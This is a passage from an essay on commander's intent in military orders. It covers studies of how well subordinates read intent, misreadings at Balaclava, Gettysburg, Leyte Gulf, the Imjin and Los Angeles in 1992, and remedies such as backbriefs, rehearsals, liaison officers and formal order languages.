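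Commanders may be no better at noticing. When Farrell asked the groups in the 2004 headquarters to rate one another's consistency, the command group often gave high ratings, while the officers responsible for operations often gave their colleagues 50 percent or less. In *Battle Command Teams' Workload*, Sterling and Burns found something similar in a US Army experiment at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Objective measures of agreement between team members' mental models were low compared with more subjective measures of how well they understood the situation.

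So commanders can't rely on a general question such as "Is everybody clear?", since the officers who are wrong may sincerely answer yes.

### What has changed since?

Stewart concluded in 2008 that researchers had no validated measure of common intent to check other measures against, and no basis for saying how much common intent a force needs. He reviewed a proposal by Geoffrey Hone, Ian Whitworth and Andy Farmilo that commanders read the orders their subordinates had written and judge whether these used the available forces to best serve the commander's intent. This would fix the main problem with Shattuck's scoring by allowing more than one right answer, but nobody had tested it when Stewart wrote, and a generous commander would still inflate the score.

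In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) treated shared interpretation of intent as something a unit could measure and improve, and tried this with 166 soldiers. Very little work seems to have been published since 2015 on how often military subordinates read intent correctly.

Newer research has mostly taken a computational approach. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) describes a language model that learns to extract goals and constraints from written strategies. This work addresses the stated part of intent, but not how subordinates interpret it.

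*Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) comes closer, with a game in which people and software agents had to work out what a partner wanted from incomplete or ambiguous instructions. Most people succeeded, but on average three or four failed on each instruction, including some who usually did well. People did worst when the partner asked for "the red key" while walking towards a blue one. One red key lay in the open and another was behind a locked blue door. The partner was already fetching the blue key, so the helpful response was to bring the red key from the open so the pair could unlock both doors and reach a gem. Some people went for the red key behind the blue door instead.

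The game had one partner, a small grid and a clear goal, so its success rate can't be applied to a battalion. The best available evidence on soldiers is still Shattuck's 32 episodes from the 1990s. His experiment requires little more than an order, a few situation reports and a video camera, but nobody appears to have repeated it on a larger scale.

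## What has gone wrong when sender and receiver assumed different things?

Shattuck's company commanders misread their orders on paper. Misreadings in real operations have cost lives, but the evidence about them comes mostly from reports, speeches and memoirs by people with a reputation to defend. Some of the best-known cases happened within a single army or navy, between officers who should have had much in common.

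### Balaclava, 1854

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, Russian troops attacked the British supply base at Balaclava. They overran several small forts on the Causeway Heights, a low ridge dividing the plain into a north and a south valley, and captured nine British guns. The British commander, Lord Raglan, was watching from much higher ground. David writes in *The Charge of the Light Brigade* that at 10.40 a member of Raglan's staff shouted that the Russians were going to take the guns away.

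Raglan ordered Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry in the valley, to "advance rapidly to the front, follow the enemy" and try to stop them "carrying away the guns". Horse artillery could accompany the cavalry, and French cavalry was on their left. The order ended with "Immediate".

From the high ground it was obvious which guns Raglan meant, and he assumed Lucan knew. Lucan could see neither the guns nor the enemy. In a speech to the House of Lords in March 1855, recorded in Hansard's *Report of the Battle of Balaklava*, Lucan said he had asked Captain Lewis Nolan, who had brought the order, where and what to attack. He said Nolan pointed to the far end of the valley and answered, "There, my Lord, is your enemy; there are your guns!"

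A Russian battery stood at that end, with more guns and riflemen along both sides of the approach. Lucan sent the Light Brigade straight at it. About 260 of the brigade's 673 men were killed or wounded, and it lost 475 horses, according to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Balaklava*.

The two men also disagreed about an earlier order. Well over half an hour before Nolan arrived, Raglan had written, "Cavalry to advance and take advantage of any opportunity to recover the heights", and had promised infantry in support. Raglan thought Lucan had ignored this order, and he meant the later one to repeat it. In a letter that Lucan read to the Lords, also printed in Hansard, Raglan complained that Lucan had never seen the connection between the two orders. A reader who saw it would have known that "the front" meant the heights.

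Lucan had been waiting for the infantry, most of whom, he said, were sitting or lying down with their weapons piled. He took the later order for a completely new one. He and Raglan also disagreed about a full stop in the earlier order. Lucan's original had the full stop, so it told the cavalry to advance "on two fronts", but Raglan's copy lacked it, so the phrase applied to the infantry.

Lucan also inferred from the mention of the French that they were going to join the attack, since he saw no other reason for Raglan to tell him where they were. He thought that holding back would leave them to fight alone. Raglan seems to have meant only that they were available, since he later criticised Lucan for not inviting their help. Grice would have expected a listener who receives a fact without a reason for it to infer one, as Lucan did.

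Raglan and Lucan also disagreed about how far an order binds the person who receives it. Lucan and Lord Cardigan, who led the attack, both thought it useless and dangerous. "We have no choice but to obey," Lucan told Cardigan, according to the historian Christopher Hibbert's narrative on The Victorian Web. That evening Raglan told Lucan that a lieutenant general should have used his discretion and not made the charge. Lucan replied in Parliament by citing the Queen's Regulations, which required officers to obey an order brought by an aide-de-camp as readily as if the general had given it in person. Raglan's order did not cover this point, and Lucan could not have settled it by seeing the battlefield better.

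Historians still argue about whom to blame. Nolan died at the start of the charge, so nobody could ask him what he had been pointing at. Lucan said that General Richard Airey, who signed the order, had given Nolan his instructions orally before writing them down, so Nolan may have known exactly which guns Raglan wanted. Raglan blamed Lucan for not watching the enemy. Lucan claimed that the Russians were not removing the guns, in which case Raglan had misread the scene despite his vantage point.

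The words of the order were a better guide than Lucan allowed. According to Dickens Journals Online, a critic argued in the House of Commons that the order could not apply to a stationary force. It makes little sense to "follow" an enemy who is standing still, or to stop him carrying away guns that he is firing.

Lucan's first report of the battle also casts some doubt on the popular version, in which he simply mistook one set of guns for another. He wrote it two days later, on 27 October, and The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed it. In it he says that he was to stop the enemy carrying off the guns the Turkish troops had lost that morning, so by then he knew which guns Raglan meant. He may have found out after the charge, or he may have supposed on the day that the Russians had already dragged the guns down the valley, to the place where Nolan was pointing.

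### Gettysburg, 1863

On 1 July 1863, the first day of the Battle of Gettysburg in the American Civil War, Confederate troops drove the Union army back through the town to Cemetery Hill. The Confederate commander, Robert E. Lee, wanted the hill before the enemy could fortify it. He sent a message to Lieutenant General Richard Ewell, whose corps was closest. Ewell did not attack, Union troops dug in overnight, and Lee lost the battle over the next two days.

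No written record of the message seems to exist, so nobody can give its exact words. Writers usually quote Lee as telling Ewell to take the hill "if practicable". HistoryNet says the phrase first appeared in print in a report that Lee filed in January 1864, more than six months after the battle. Lee wrote there, in a single sentence, that he had instructed Ewell to carry the hill "if he found it practicable" and to avoid a general engagement until the rest of the army arrived.

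A second HistoryNet article gives a more encouraging version, in which Lee tells Ewell, "You only need press those people to secure possession of the heights", and then, "Do this, if possible." This resembles what Walter Taylor, the staff officer who carried the message, recalled in a memoir of the 1870s. An officer would probably feel pushed to attack by Taylor's version, but might well take the version in Lee's report as a warning to be careful.

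The standard explanation is that Lee meant "if practicable" as a courtesy and assumed a corps commander would attack if he had any reasonable chance, while Ewell took the words literally. Lee liked to give discretionary orders, and his best subordinate, Thomas "Stonewall" Jackson, took them as licence to be bold. Jackson died in May 1863, and Ewell replaced him. Ewell had led the corps for only about a month and was more used to Jackson's orders, which left little room for discussion.

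If this is right, Ewell was much like the lieutenant at the bridge who transfers to a new company commander without knowing his habits.

But Lee's style does not seem to have worked so reliably with Jackson. The blog post *issuing and receiving orders* (2012) lists Jackson's performance in the Seven Days battles of 1862, along with those of three generals at Gettysburg, among the episodes that people blame on Lee's nebulous orders. The post also suggests that Lee had written orders this way since his unsuccessful campaign in western Virginia, before Jackson served under him. Jackson also might not have attacked the hill. HistoryNet notes that he was careful about reconnaissance, and that his own men accidentally shot him while he was scouting.

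Ewell may also have understood Lee correctly. One of his three divisions was still on the road, he did not know what lay behind the hill, and he had orders not to start a general engagement. An officer who is told to attack if practicable, and decides after looking at the ground that it isn't, has followed his orders. Lee may have been disappointed by the decision even if Ewell read the order as he meant it.

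A blunter explanation is that Lee wrote bad orders. Padre Steve (2022), a military history blogger, quotes Lee's biographer Michael Korda, who thinks "if practicable" gave subordinates "a kind of escape clause", since they could always argue afterwards that the action had not been practicable. Korda's complaint has some force, but any commander who really wants the person on the spot to decide also offers an escape clause.

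Opinion about Ewell has moved back and forth with little new evidence about the message. In a dissertation on the decision, Bednarski reports that critics vilified Ewell for about 130 years, historians seemed to vindicate him in the 1990s, and several have criticised him again since.

### Leyte Gulf, 1944

Halsey's message about Task Force 34 is much better documented. In October 1944, two fleets protected the American troops landing on Leyte in the Philippines. Vice Admiral Thomas Kinkaid's Seventh Fleet carried the troops, guarded the landing area, and answered to General Douglas MacArthur. Admiral William Halsey's Third Fleet had the large carriers and fast battleships, and answered to Nimitz in Hawaii. As Naval Gazing's *The World Wonders* (2020) explains, the two chains of command did not meet below the Pentagon.

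The Japanese hoped to lure Halsey north with a force of carriers that had few aircraft. Battleships under Vice Admiral Takeo Kurita would meanwhile come through the San Bernardino Strait and attack the landing from the north.

On the afternoon of 24 October, with Kurita on his way, Halsey sent his fleet a message headed "Battle Plan". Under the plan, four battleships, with cruisers and destroyers, "will be formed as Task Force 34" under Vice Admiral Willis Lee and would "engage decisively at long ranges". Halsey meant this as a plan he might put into effect later. Kinkaid was not an addressee, but his radio operators intercepted the message and showed it to him, according to Weapons and Warfare. Kinkaid took "will be formed" for an order already in force and concluded that the battleships were guarding the strait. Nimitz and the naval staff in Washington thought so too.

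Halsey cleared up the ambiguity only for his own commanders, and Kinkaid never heard the clarification. Halsey told his commanders over short-range radio that the task force "will be formed when directed by me", as quoted in Subliblog's *The Battle of Leyte Gulf* (2019). Lee's official *Report of Operations of Task Force Thirty-Four* (1944) records the same condition and times it at 17.13.

That evening Halsey took all his available ships after the carriers and reported that he was "proceeding north with three groups". The battleships were sailing among his three carrier groups, so to him the phrase meant everything he had. A reader who already believed Task Force 34 was a separate force would conclude that it had stayed behind.

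| Time | What happened | What Kinkaid knew |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October, 15.12 | Halsey sends the battle plan | Reads it by interception |
| 17.13 | Halsey tells his commanders that he will form the task force only on his order | Nothing |
| 20.10 | Halsey starts moving north with the battleships | Learns that "three groups" are going |
| 25 October, shortly after midnight | Kurita passes through the unguarded strait | Nothing |
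| 02.53 | Halsey's fleet forms Task Force 34, far to the north | Nothing |
| About 04.00 | Kinkaid asks where the task force is | Waits, because the question takes two and a half hours to reach Halsey |
| 06.53 | A patrol plane sights Kurita's ships close to Kinkaid's escort carriers | Hears of the attack about half an hour later |
| 07.05 | Halsey answers that the battleships are with him | Gets the answer after the fighting has begun |

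Kurita's battleships and cruisers caught a group of small, slow escort carriers and their screen. Kinkaid's account, the U.S. Navy's *Preliminary Action Report of Engagements in Leyte Gulf and off Samar Island* (1944), lists two escort carriers, two destroyers and a destroyer escort as sunk, and attributes the loss of one of the carriers to a suicide plane. The surviving ships and their aircraft fought so hard that Kurita turned back, and the Americans won the battle as a whole.

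Halsey's message was badly worded for anyone outside his fleet. Kinkaid, Nimitz and officers in Washington all misread it in the same way, so the fault is more likely to lie in the wording than in any one reader. In Halsey's defence, he had not written it for Kinkaid, who intercepted it and could easily miss the correction sent two hours later.

The plan gave a clue, though not a decisive one, that if Halsey went north, at least part of Task Force 34 would go with him. It included his flagship, the battleship *New Jersey*. But Willis Lee's organisation for the task force had a version labelled for use with the fleet flagship present, which implies another for when it was absent.

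Accounts also differ on what the other admirals believed. According to Naval Gazing, Kinkaid misread the verb and thought that the task force already existed. According to Weapons and Warfare, he and the others assumed that Halsey would order his plan into effect. If so, they read the message correctly but were wrong about Halsey.

The second version deserves more weight than it usually gets, because some of Halsey's own subordinates knew the wording and still expected him to guard the strait. Rear Admiral Gerald Bogan, who commanded one of the carrier groups, called the flagship to report that the navigation lights in the strait had come on, and wanted to offer the battleships air cover there. Willis Lee sent a similar warning, but Halsey's staff dismissed both men.

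This arose from different assumptions about what the Third Fleet was for. Halsey's orders were to cover and support the landing, but they also provided that if a chance arose to destroy a major part of the enemy fleet, "such destruction becomes the primary task". According to *Calmness, Courage, and Efficiency*, the Naval History and Heritage Command official history that quotes this passage, Kinkaid and MacArthur believed that protecting the landing came first, while Halsey saw his mission as potentially much more offensive. Kinkaid later maintained that he and Halsey each had a clearly stated mission. Halsey's mission was stated clearly enough, but the two men ranked its parts differently.

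Slow communications made matters worse. MacArthur had forbidden Kinkaid to contact Halsey directly and sent all their traffic through a radio station on the island of Manus, which could not handle the volume. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Battle of Leyte Gulf in Detail* adds that at some key points each admiral knew what the other was doing only by intercepting his messages.

The confusion led to a second misreading later that morning. Nimitz could not work out where the battleships were, so he asked Halsey. American radio operators added nonsense to both ends of their messages to hinder codebreakers, and marked off this padding with double letters. Nimitz's message ended with the padding "the world wonders". Halsey's signal staff left it on, and he took the question for a public rebuke. About an hour later he turned the battleships south, too late to catch Kurita and just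 as they were about to come within range of the Japanese carriers.

### The Imjin River, 1951

Officers from different countries can misunderstand each other even when they speak the same language. In April 1951, during the Korean War, a large Chinese offensive struck the British 29th Brigade along the Imjin River. The brigade served under an American division commanded by Major General Robert Soule. Chinese troops cut off one of the brigade's battalions, the Glosters, on a hill.

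The brigade's commander, Brigadier Thomas Brodie, described the position to his American superiors as "a bit sticky", which in the British Army of the time meant critical. In the usual story, Soule took it to mean difficult but under control, and so neither sent enough help nor ordered a withdrawal in time. By the morning of 25 April, when the order to withdraw came, the Glosters could no longer get out. Most of the survivors became prisoners.

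If the story is true, it is a good example of a convention that sender and receiver did not share. Brodie took for granted that a brigadier says "a bit sticky" only in serious trouble. An American who expected officers to call a disaster a disaster would hear the same words as mildly reassuring.

It is harder to establish how much the phrase mattered, because retellings differ over who heard it. In War History Online's *The Miscommunication That Doomed the ‘Glorious Glosters’*, Brodie says "Things are a bit sticky, sir" to Soule. But a British officer quoted by the historian Max Hastings remembered Brodie saying it to corps headquarters, one level higher.

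*More on That Sticky Situation at the Imjin River* (2016) concludes that the exchange did take place, but notes that the sources seem to be British. One of them, Anthony Farrar-Hockley, was the Glosters' adjutant and was on the hill with them, so he is unlikely to have heard the conversation. An American account of what Soule understood would be better evidence than these British sources.

Soule's actions suggest that he largely understood how serious the situation was. According to the history on Korean War Online, early on 24 April he told Brodie to move a reserve battalion into the four-mile gap beside the Glosters and to send tanks and infantry up the road to reinforce them. The relief force did not get through.

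Haskew quotes a message from earlier that year in which Brodie told his troops, "You are only to give ground on my orders", and said that he did not intend to retire unless higher authority ordered it. Soule may have delayed a withdrawal partly because Brodie did not seem to want one. Brodie's understatement may have contributed to that impression, but the number of Chinese troops and the width of the brigade's front contributed much more to the loss of the Glosters. EBSCO's *Battle of Imjin River* puts the attacking force at about 27,000.

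### Los Angeles, 1992

The last case comes from the Los Angeles riots, which broke out on 29 April 1992 after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. The government sent in the National Guard, and later soldiers and about 1,500 Marines. Some Marines patrolled with the police.

In We Are The Mighty's version, police officers and Marines responded together to a domestic dispute. Someone in the house fired a shotgun loaded with birdshot and hit one of the officers, who called on the Marines to cover him. He wanted them to aim their rifles at the house and be ready to shoot if necessary. To the Marines, "cover" meant firing at the enemy so that a comrade could move, and they fired about 200 rounds into the house.

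Neither side was careless. Both could see the house, and both wanted the officer to be safe. The Marines immediately did what they had been trained to do, and more of the same training would only have made them faster. The officer had been hit by birdshot and could not reasonably have explained himself at greater length. Neither had any reason to ask what the word meant, because each already had a clear meaning for it. The battalion and company commanders in Shattuck's experiments who disagreed about "delay" were in a similar position, even though they belonged to the same army.

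The evidence for this story is thin, however. Most retellings seem to go back to a 1994 book by Major General James Delk, who commanded the National Guard in the riots and was presumably not at the house. Some versions put the house in Compton, which had its own police force, rather than in the area covered by the Los Angeles police. In an earlier article, *The 1992 Los Angeles Riots*, Delk praises the troops' restraint because "only 20 rounds were fired in Los Angeles", a tenth of the number in the story. He was writing about his Guardsmen, so the two figures need not conflict, but the article gives no hint of the incident.

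According to the Marine Corps Association's *1992*, the worst of the violence was over by the time the Marines arrived. The calmer period would have been a good opportunity for sender and receiver to check that they used terms the same way.

### What was missing?

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the result would have changed if just one thing had been different: if the receiver had seen what the sender saw, had used words in the same way, or had known the sender well enough to predict what he wanted.

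| Case | What was mainly missing | What might have prevented the error | Support for the thesis about implicit intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balaclava | A shared view of the situation | Naming the guns, or showing Lucan the view from the heights | Moderate. Most of the confusion came from missing information, but not the dispute about discretion |
| Gettysburg | Knowledge of the person, if anything | A plain statement of how much risk Lee would accept | Weak, because Ewell may have understood |
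| Leyte Gulf | A shared convention about "will be formed", and a copy of the correction | Sending the second message to everyone who might have read the first | Moderate. Poor drafting and slow radio explain much of it, but not the different views of the mission |
| Imjin River | A shared convention about understatement | Saying "critical" | Strong if the story is accurate, which is doubtful |
| Los Angeles | A shared convention about "cover" | Agreeing on the word beforehand | Strong, but on thin evidence |

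All five cases fit the claim that the words of an order do not settle what the sender wants. That claim is fairly weak, because missing information is enough to make it true. The stronger claim is that people need shared expectations and values, of the kind Pigeau and McCann describe, as well as shared facts. Balaclava mostly doesn't support the stronger claim, because if Lucan had ridden up to join Raglan for five minutes, he would have seen which guns to attack, however little else the two men had in common.

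The seldom-retold parts of these stories are better evidence for the stronger claim. Raglan expected a senior officer to refuse a senseless attack, and Lucan expected a court martial if he refused. Halsey and Kinkaid disagreed about whether sinking carriers mattered more than guarding a beach. Seeing the same ground or agreeing on what the words meant would not have resolved either disagreement, because each was about what a commander ought to value.

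A few extra words would have prevented nearly all of the damage. "The guns on the heights" would have saved the Light Brigade, and "if I so order" might have saved several ships. Forces should try to learn from this, but Raglan left out the words because, from where he stood, nobody could have thought of any other guns. A sender can add the missing words only after noticing that somebody might need them, and the assumptions that cause the most trouble are those senders don't notice they are making. A standing arrangement, such as a liaison officer who knows both vocabularies, may therefore help more than telling people to write clearly.

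These cases cannot show how often orders fail this way, because writers chose them for ending badly and nobody collects the equally vague orders that subordinates read correctly. Hindsight also makes the right reading look more obvious than it was. Halsey's pursuit of the carriers seems foolish now, but he did not know they were decoys with few aircraft, and his written orders made destroying the enemy fleet his main task.

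The stories also become exaggerated. In March 1855, five months after Balaclava, a member of Parliament told the Commons, in Hansard's *Case of the Earl of Lucan*, that the mistake had killed 300 soldiers, more than the museum's figure for killed and wounded together. Retellings tend to omit details that distract from the fatal phrase, such as Lucan's earlier order, the limit on Ewell's attack, or the relief force that Soule ordered up the road.

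Success can also make a vague order look better than it was. Before Trafalgar, Nelson told his captains that none of them could do very wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. If he had lost the battle, historians might now cite that sentence as careless drafting that caused the defeat.

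## How can a force build shared assumptions and check them?

Besides writing clearer orders, a force can reduce these misreadings by giving its people more in common before any order arrives, through schools, doctrine, war games and long service together. It can also look for remaining differences before the enemy exposes them, through backbriefs, rehearsals, "what if" questions and liaison officers. These checks show whether the teaching worked, but they can't replace it, because a difference discovered on the evening before an attack may take years of schooling to remove.

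### Building shared background

Disagreements about the meaning of a word are probably the easiest to prevent. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* describes how the US Marine Corps tried to prevent them for the term "commander's intent". The Corps' university adopted one definition for all its schools, from the academies for staff noncommissioned officers to the war college, so that Marines who changed units would still mean the same thing by the term. The definition required an intent statement to include an end state but made the purpose optional. A Marine who learned it would still have had to resolve the difference with a soldier whose army treats purpose as essential.

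Prussian-style war games can teach officers how much risk to accept, which a fixed vocabulary can't. Because the officers hear the criticism together, each also knows that the others have learned the same lesson.

Soldiers who serve together also get to know one another as individuals. Finney and Klug (2016), in *Mission Command in the 21st Century*, argue that trust takes time and familiarity, and is hard to build when parts of a unit are on different posts or even continents. They praise Lieutenant Colonel Hal Moore, whose battalion fought in the Ia Drang valley in Vietnam in 1965. Moore had worked constantly to make his unit share his understanding of helicopter operations and of the fighting to come, and they have no doubt that this saved lives.

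That may well be true, but it is a judgement about one battalion, with no similar battalion to compare it with. Time under the same superior made no visible difference to the company commanders in Shattuck's study. Moore's officers had spent their time together working on the problems they were about to face, which may be what makes such time useful.

### A backbrief at Harn

Armies use overlapping names for the conversations that follow an order. *Types of Rehearsals*, a US Army newsletter from the early 1990s, describes two backbriefs. In the first, subordinates repeat what the commander wants them to do and why, and list any tasks the order implies. In the second, after making their own plans, they explain how they will carry out the mission. A later newsletter, *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, calls the first conversation a confirmation brief and keeps "backbrief" mainly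 for the second. The Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* combines the two under "confirmation brief".

The fictional attack on Harn shows why it matters that subordinates describe a plan, whatever the conversation is called. B Company must seize the north end of the bridge by 0530 to prevent the bridge's demolition. The battalion commander hears nothing wrong when the company commander repeats this correctly, adds that the brigade needs the bridge to reach the highway, and names an implied task, cutting the wires to the explosives.

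Two hours later B Company's commander returns with a plan. The boats will leave at 0430, and the company should have the north end by 0520. One platoon will then lay mines across the road north, because enemy tanks could reach the river by noon and the end state includes being ready to meet them. When the brigade wants to cross, the platoon will need about 40 minutes to lift the mines.

The plan fits the words of the order. But the battalion commander expects the brigade's leading vehicles to be on the south bank at 0600, ready to drive straight over the bridge, and asks when B Company expects them. Its commander says mid-morning, because on the last two exercises engineers spent hours inspecting the bridge before they let anything heavy onto it.

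The order sets a 0600 deadline for seizing the bridge but doesn't give the brigade's arrival time. The battalion commander had never thought of the two times as separate. They agree that B Company will stack its mines beside the road and leave it open. The battalion commander then tells the other two companies about the timing, since they have read the same order.

Repeating the order could not have revealed the problem, because an officer who expects the brigade at 0600 and one who expects it at 1000 will repeat the same words.

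The plan is much better evidence. Suppose the battalion commander thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B Company has the timing wrong. Suppose half of all officers with the wrong timing would block the road with mines, but only one in a hundred with the right timing would. A plan that includes mines then raises the chance of a misunderstanding to about 93 percent, while a plan without them lowers it only to about 11 percent. A smooth backbrief should therefore reassure a commander less than it probably does.

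Repetition is still worth the minute it takes, because it catches misheard times and forgotten tasks.

The commander also has to decide which differences to correct. In the foreword to Finney and Klug's book, Lieutenant General Robert Brown uses a diagram by a retired general, James Dubik, in which a box represents the commander's intent. The commander's ideal solution is in the middle. If a subordinate's solution is elsewhere in the box, the commander should accept it along with the risk. Only a solution outside the box calls for coaching, as B Company's mines do. A landing place half a kilometre from the one the battalion commander would have picked is still inside the box, and a commander who corrects that too has gone back to detailed command.

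### Rehearsals and liaison officers

A backbrief compares one subordinate's understanding with the commander's, but two subordinates can each satisfy the commander and still misunderstand each other. Suppose A Company plans to attack the town when it hears firing from the bridge, while B Company plans to rush the bridge when it hears A Company attacking the town. Each plan is sensible on its own, but neither company will start because each is waiting for the other.

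In a combined arms rehearsal, leaders go through the operation together after issuing their own orders. In a rehearsal at Harn, they would find the problem almost at once, because nobody would move.

*Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* ranks six ways of rehearsing by the time and resources they need. A full dress rehearsal, with every soldier and vehicle, needs the most, and talking through the critical moments by radio needs the least. Full dress gives the most detailed understanding but may attract the enemy's attention. The most popular choice is a scale model of the ground, sometimes large enough to walk on. According to *Types of Rehearsals*, 38 percent of task forces at the Army's combat training centres did less than this, using backbriefs as their only rehearsal.

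Even a rehearsal relies on shared background knowledge. In the U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose*, a commander opens by comparing the defence to the offensive line of an American football team. One position is the centre, others are the guard and tackle, and together they give the quarterback time to throw. Most American officers would understand at once, but a British officer on attachment might not, and might nod anyway. The participants then fight out the plan in real time, however, so an officer who misunderstood will probably soon reveal it by putting a unit in the wrong place.

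Liaison officers help where two headquarters have little in common and may not realise it. A liaison officer works inside another headquarters as the personal representative of the commander who sent them. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Commander and Staff Guide to Liaison Function* (2019) lists four functions: to monitor both organisations, coordinate their activities, advise the host on what the sending unit can and can't do, and assist by passing information between them. Monitoring includes learning the operating styles of the commanders and their staffs. At Leyte, a liaison officer from Halsey's staff at Kinkaid's headquarters could have told Kinkaid how Halsey used "will be formed", or at least known whom to ask.

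Liaison depends on whom the sending commander picks. A good liaison officer is usually someone the commander would rather keep, and the center still reports significant problems with how units select, train and employ liaison officers.

### Asking "what if?"

Backbriefs and rehearsals mostly follow the plan, so the lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge until 1800 could do well in both without mentioning the explosives. The company commander can find out whether the lieutenant would save the bridge or destroy it by asking, "What if you are about to lose it at five o'clock?"

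Orvis and colleagues turned this kind of question into a training method. They interviewed company commanders and their subordinate leaders at three Army posts, and found that many already asked "what if" questions in spare moments, each in their own way. Commanders tended to ask one question after another without discussing why an answer did or didn't match their intent. The researchers designed a folding, waterproof pocket card to guide leaders through the process. The leader describes a scenario, changes one thing about it, asks subordinates what they would do and why, and then explains how their reasoning compares with the leader's own.

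In their sample scenario, which doesn't involve combat, a soldier deployed in Afghanistan is having marital trouble, and another soldier, back from leave, reports seeing the first soldier's wife flirting with several men in a bar. The commander's stated intent is "Mission first. People always." The details can also vary, since the husband might be about to go on leave himself, or several other people might have seen her. Two officers could both sincerely accept the slogan and give quite different answers about what to do.

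The trial involved 166 soldiers in 49 teams of three to five. After about 25 minutes learning the method, they filled in questionnaires, including one that measured how closely subordinates' answers matched their leader's. The leaders then ran a 45- to 75-minute discussion of one tactical and one social scenario, and everyone filled in a second set of questionnaires. Agreement with the leader rose significantly, as did two measures of team cohesion. Seventy percent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

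The result is encouraging but doesn't establish much. The study had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from answering similar questions twice, or from talking for an hour, whatever the topic. The researchers had also told leaders to use the scenarios to emphasize the points of intent that mattered to them.

Some were existing teams from the same unit, but others were formed just for the day, with a randomly chosen leader. An hour's talk might easily improve agreement among strangers and add little for people who have worked together for a year. The researchers wrote their own measure of agreement, and nobody tested whether the teams later made better decisions or still agreed a week later. A stronger trial would give some intact units the hour's talk and others an hour of ordinary planning, then put all of them through surprises like Shattuck's.

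Commanders can also check more quickly by trying out an intent statement on a few readers before issuing it, as the US Joint Staff suggests in a 2020 paper on mission command. In *Commander's Intent: Less is Better*, Army captain Joel Dotterer gives company commanders a sentence to complete, "If we do nothing else during tomorrow's mission, we must ..." He meant it to help them write shorter intent statements, but it could also serve as a quick check if the battalion commander and each company commander completed it separately and compared answers. At Harn, one might write "save the bridge" and another "get the brigade across early", a difference worth discussing.

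### Could a formal language make intent explicit?

Some researchers have tried to reduce the need for shared assumptions by making orders more exact. They did this because military message formats had fixed fields for many things but left the most important part of an order, including the intent, in ordinary prose, which someone had to translate before a computer simulation could use it.

Hieb and Schade (2007) observed that modellers had no well-established method for representing command intent. They worked on Battle Management Language, a planned open standard for orders and reports. It has to convey a commander's goals and concept of operations while being unambiguous enough for machines to process. A formal grammar fixes which terms a message may contain and how they combine, much as in a programming language. The basic scheme covers five questions, shown here for B Company.

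| Question | Entry | What the reader still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | B Company | What the company is capable of tonight |
| What? | Seize | What "seize" means, and how to do it |
| Where? | North end of the Harn bridge | How much of the road beyond it to hold |
| When? | By 0530 | Whether 0540 is still worth heavy losses |
| Why? | To prevent demolition | What to do if the bridge has already gone |

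The middle column is useful because software can check that every task has a unit and a time, or that two companies aren't due on the same road at once. A required entry for the start time would also have exposed the gap in Halsey's battle plan.

The right-hand column holds the shared background. An infantry company needs only the word "seize" because its training supplies the rest, whereas a robot that cannot plan may need the task broken down into actions it can execute directly. Two armies with different doctrines could agree on a list of verbs and still expect different behaviour from the same verb.

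A formal intent statement could list the conditions of the end state, such as possession of the ridge and a crossing that carries the brigade's vehicles, and a computer could report whether each was met. But if B Company can achieve only one, it needs to know which matters more. The commander could add a ranking, but the ranking, like any added words, would need interpreting in cases the commander hadn't considered. Formal languages therefore seem best suited to what the Germans spelled out on the way to Sedan, such as routes and timings.

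### Time, turnover and thinking alike

Every check takes time from people preparing to fight. While company commanders attend an hour-long battalion rehearsal, they can't rehearse their own soldiers, and that hour may be the last of daylight. The Joint Staff warns senior commanders against overloading a busy subordinate with visits, particularly if each visitor brings a different message. With an hour to spare before Harn, the battalion commander should probably spend it hearing plans and asking about a few likely surprises rather than having the order recited.

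Building shared assumptions takes far longer, and frequent reassignment keeps undoing the work. The Department of Defense's *Permanent Change of Station Targeted Reductions Review and Personnel Policy Changes* (2025) reports that 260,000 to 280,000 US service members move to a new post each year, and acknowledges that this sometimes disrupts unit cohesion. Even senior commanders typically serve only two to three years, according to War Room (2025), a publication of the Army War College. If a battalion commander and four company commanders each stay for two years, one of the five will be replaced about every five months on average.

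In a 2025 paper drawing on interviews with 21 soldiers, Army captain Thor Rushing found that the usual handover of two weeks, or 30 days for a new commander, was often cut to days or hours, or did not happen at all. He proposes a one-page brief, backed by an organised digital archive, that covers urgent tasks, regular meetings, useful contacts and unfinished projects. This would save newcomers a lot of trouble, but it leaves out unspoken assumptions. A new company commander would also benefit, for example, from a line on what the battalion commander means by "as soon as possible".

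In May 2025 the Pentagon directed the services to cut spending on discretionary moves, by 10 percent in fiscal 2027 and rising to 50 percent in 2030. *Pentagon Eyes Fewer PCS Moves for Troops to Cut Costs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, notes that people who move less may learn less about the wider military. In Clark's terms, staying put builds personal common ground, while moving around builds the communal kind that lets strangers work together. A force that expects to fight in its peacetime units should favour staying put, but one that expects heavy casualties and improvised units has more reason to keep people moving.

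Success creates a different problem, because people who share assumptions also share mistakes. The measure that Orvis and colleagues used would have recorded a gain whenever a leader talked the team into a bad idea. Commanders can reduce this danger by letting subordinates answer a "what if" question before the commander does, and by being willing to change their minds. Subordinates may still all be wrong about the enemy in the same way, because they tend to imagine that the enemy thinks much as they do. The Joint Staff recommends addressing this with a red cell, a group whose job is to work out what the adversary would actually do.

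## When is it a mistake to rely on unstated intent?

In some operations a commander does better to write out exactly who does what and when than to depend on shared assumptions. Every army uses such detailed command, though most Western writing on command treats it as a bad habit. Kleist's staff, for example, used it in the road timetables for Sedan.

### Where detailed command works better

Relying on unstated intent is most clearly a mistake when several units must act in close sequence. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) gives obstacle breaches, helicopter assaults and river crossings as examples. Suppose the artillery will stop firing at 0527 and the infantry will advance at 0528. A lieutenant who sees an opening and advances at 0525 will run into friendly shells, however well he understands the commander's purpose, because nobody can deduce the exact minute from it.

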